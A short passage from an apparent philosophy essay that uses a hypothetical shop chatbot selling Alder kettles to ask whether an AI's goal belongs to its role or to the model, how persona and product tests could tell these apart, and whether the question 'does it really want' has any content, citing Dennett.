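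She might instead be asking whether the goal belongs to the chatbot or to a character it is playing. The shop can partly test this by giving the chatbot different names and personalities. If the goal disappears, it belonged to the role, but if it survives every such change, it is a more lasting feature of the model. She may also want to know exactly what the goal is, such as selling Alder kettles or increasing Alder's profits. The shop could test this by letting the chatbot sell a more profitable Alder toaster instead. But if two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every condition, there may be nothing further to find out, as Dennett thought.

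She may mean none of these things and still feel that something is missing. In that case she should say what difference it would make if the chatbot really wanted to sell kettles. If she can't, her question may be like the one about the falling tree, and may persist only because of the word "really".
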